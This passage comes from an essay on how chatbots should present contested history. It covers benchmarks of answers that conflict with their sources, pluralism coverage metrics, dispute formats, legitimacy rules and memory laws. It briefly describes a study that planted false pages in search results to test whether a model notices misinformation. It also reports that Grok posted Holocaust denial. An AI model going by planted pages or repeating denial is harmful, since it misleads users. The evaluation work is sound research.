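| Conflicting opinions or research | Describe the debate neutrally | 36% | 73% | 88% |
| Outdated or false pages | Use the correct information | 74% | 76% | 80% |

Questions on which historians disagree belong in the third row, where the model did worst and improved most. When it failed on such questions, it usually gave only one view or strongly favoured one. Naming the conflict first doubled its score in that row. Its score on questions with no conflict fell slightly, which could be due to chance.

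A later test casts doubt on the 36%. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in October 2026 on most of the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time without reasoning, gave the right kind of response to 82% of the contested questions when it simply answered. The two studies used different prompts for the models that judged the answers, and such judges are hard to validate. Khatri and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 92 of 100 answers, but about 90% of the answers were acceptable, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people almost as often.

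Both studies found that models respond better when they are told the correct kind of conflict. In the later study, this raised the score on contested questions from 82% to 97%. Models often misidentify the kind when they have to work it out themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash got it right 61% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model, 70%. Using a model's own guess raised one judge's scores by about four points across all questions but did not raise the other's.

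False pages are a particular problem. Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues planted a false page among the results for 96 questions on which the sources had agreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized the misinformation in 52% of these cases, but it often missed the planted page or mistook it for a sign of some other disagreement.

Cost is not a good reason to skip the check. Khatri and colleagues also tested eleven models that give a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Most were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took less than a second per question and cost at most 41 cents per thousand questions.

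For disputed history, the main fault in this test is how it defines a good answer. A response to a contested question passes if it describes the debate neutrally, and it gets no credit for accurately reporting how opinion divides. The second answer about Japan would probably pass.

### Measuring whether an answer covers the positions

Another way to test an answer is to ask the people who hold each view whether it represents them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions about politics and values. The participants wrote their own opinions, voted on other people's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a view as covered if its group gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5:

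coverage = views covered ÷ all reasonable views

The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Even when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it, average coverage was only 0.69. These results may not apply to the many models released since, or to historical questions, such as one about 1945, rather than questions about gun control. The method would still suit history if historians did the rating. By a rough count, the confident summary about Japan covers one of three positions, the two-sides answer covers two, and the last answer covers all three.

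High coverage alone does not make an answer good. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can appear more pluralistic by adding views that have no support. If an answer about Japan gave the three positions and an invented fourth, its coverage would still be 3 out of 3, but only 3 of its 4 positions would be defensible. Auditors should report both numbers. They would also need to check how much weight the answer gives each position, which neither number measures.

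Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with other people's ratings of political slant. The models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted. With only seven models, this could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a company that trains its model to seem neutral might also be training it to leave views out.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views when given the user's beliefs. A system might avoid this by listing the different views before it reads the part of the message containing the user's opinion, though nobody seems to have tried this on historical questions.

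### Short answers and where to put the dispute

An honest answer doesn't have to be long. The last answer about Japan has about a dozen more words than the confident summary. It saves space by leaving out details that a user can easily ask for. For someone who wants one line, or who is listening to a spoken answer, this would do:

> The atomic bombs and the Soviet attack together led Japan's emperor to choose surrender, but historians disagree about which mattered more.

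It names no historians and gives no evidence, so it meets only the first two requirements. But it leaves out much less important information than a line that credits only the bombs.

A company could also put the dispute in a separate notice or in a panel that opens when the user clicks.

| Format | What a reader learns without clicking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-line notice, such as "Historians disagree about this" | That there is a dispute | Doesn't identify the disputed claim or who disagrees |
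| Expandable panel | Only what its title reveals | Most readers probably won't open it |
| Dispute stated in the prose | Which claim is in dispute, and who holds each view | Takes up space in every answer |

No experiment has compared these three formats for historical disputes. Related evidence favours the prose format, since general disclaimers seem to have little effect and few people open sources. He and Liu's participants did open many sources in a collapsible list, but they needed the sources to write an essay.

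A dispute is probably best stated in a sentence of the prose, next to the claim it qualifies, with the documents and longer arguments in a panel. Readers may stop before they reach a warning in the sixth paragraph. If a company has room only for a notice, "Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack did more to make Japan surrender" is much better than "This topic is disputed".

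### Who decides that a dispute is legitimate?

Any system that reports disputes needs a rule for which ones to include. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. The second criterion makes sense for questions about values, but for questions about what happened, it would include any myth that enough people believe.

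A better rule for history would be to include a position if historians who work with the original evidence defend it in print and other specialists take their arguments seriously enough to answer them. Hasegawa's explanation qualifies, since Frank has debated it with him at length. Holocaust denial doesn't qualify, because specialists have examined how deniers use evidence and found it dishonest. An answer could still include an official claim that lacks such support, as long as it attributes the claim to the government.

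This rule has weaknesses. It favours countries with many universities and a free press, and it would be slow to admit a new argument or a community's oral history. Where a government punishes historians for dissent, a lack of published disagreement doesn't show that they agree. Specialists will also sometimes dispute whether someone deserves an answer.

A company cannot avoid these judgements, but it can make them easier to challenge. It could publish its rule and its list of disputed questions, name the historians it consulted, and keep a public record of changes, much as Wikipedia does. Critics could then object to a particular decision, instead of having to guess from a chatbot's answers whether anyone decided anything.

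### Laws about the past

Companies also have to follow laws on historical memory, which forbid or require certain accounts of the past. Some of these laws are compatible with an honest answer. Germany and France, among other countries, punish Holocaust denial, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Holocaust-denying posts by the chatbot Grok to an existing investigation of the social network X. Germany's law makes exceptions for teaching, research and reporting, so a chatbot there should be able to explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong.

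Other laws protect an official story. In 2014 Russia made it a crime to knowingly spread false information about the Soviet Union's actions in the Second World War. Two years later, a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 roubles for sharing an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Soviet troops did invade Poland that September, about two weeks after the Germans. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which makes it hard for them to answer frankly about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

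Some parliaments have classified historical events by law. In 2006 Ukraine's parliament declared the famine of 1932 and 1933 a genocide and made it unlawful to deny this publicly. An answer can attribute that decision to the parliament, as it would any institution's position, and then explain that historians disagree about Stalin's intent. The European Court of Human Rights has distinguished between facts and classification. In 2015 it ruled that Switzerland had violated the free speech of Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, by convicting him for denying that the mass killing of Armenians was a genocide, although he had not denied that massacres took place.

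When the law forbids an accurate answer, the worst response is to give the official account in the usual neutral voice, because the user has no way to know that anything is missing. A company could tell the user that local law limits what the chatbot can say. If the law forbids even that, the chatbot should refuse to answer. The company should apply the restriction by country, not by language, so that a Russian speaker in Latvia does not get an answer restricted by a law that does not apply there.
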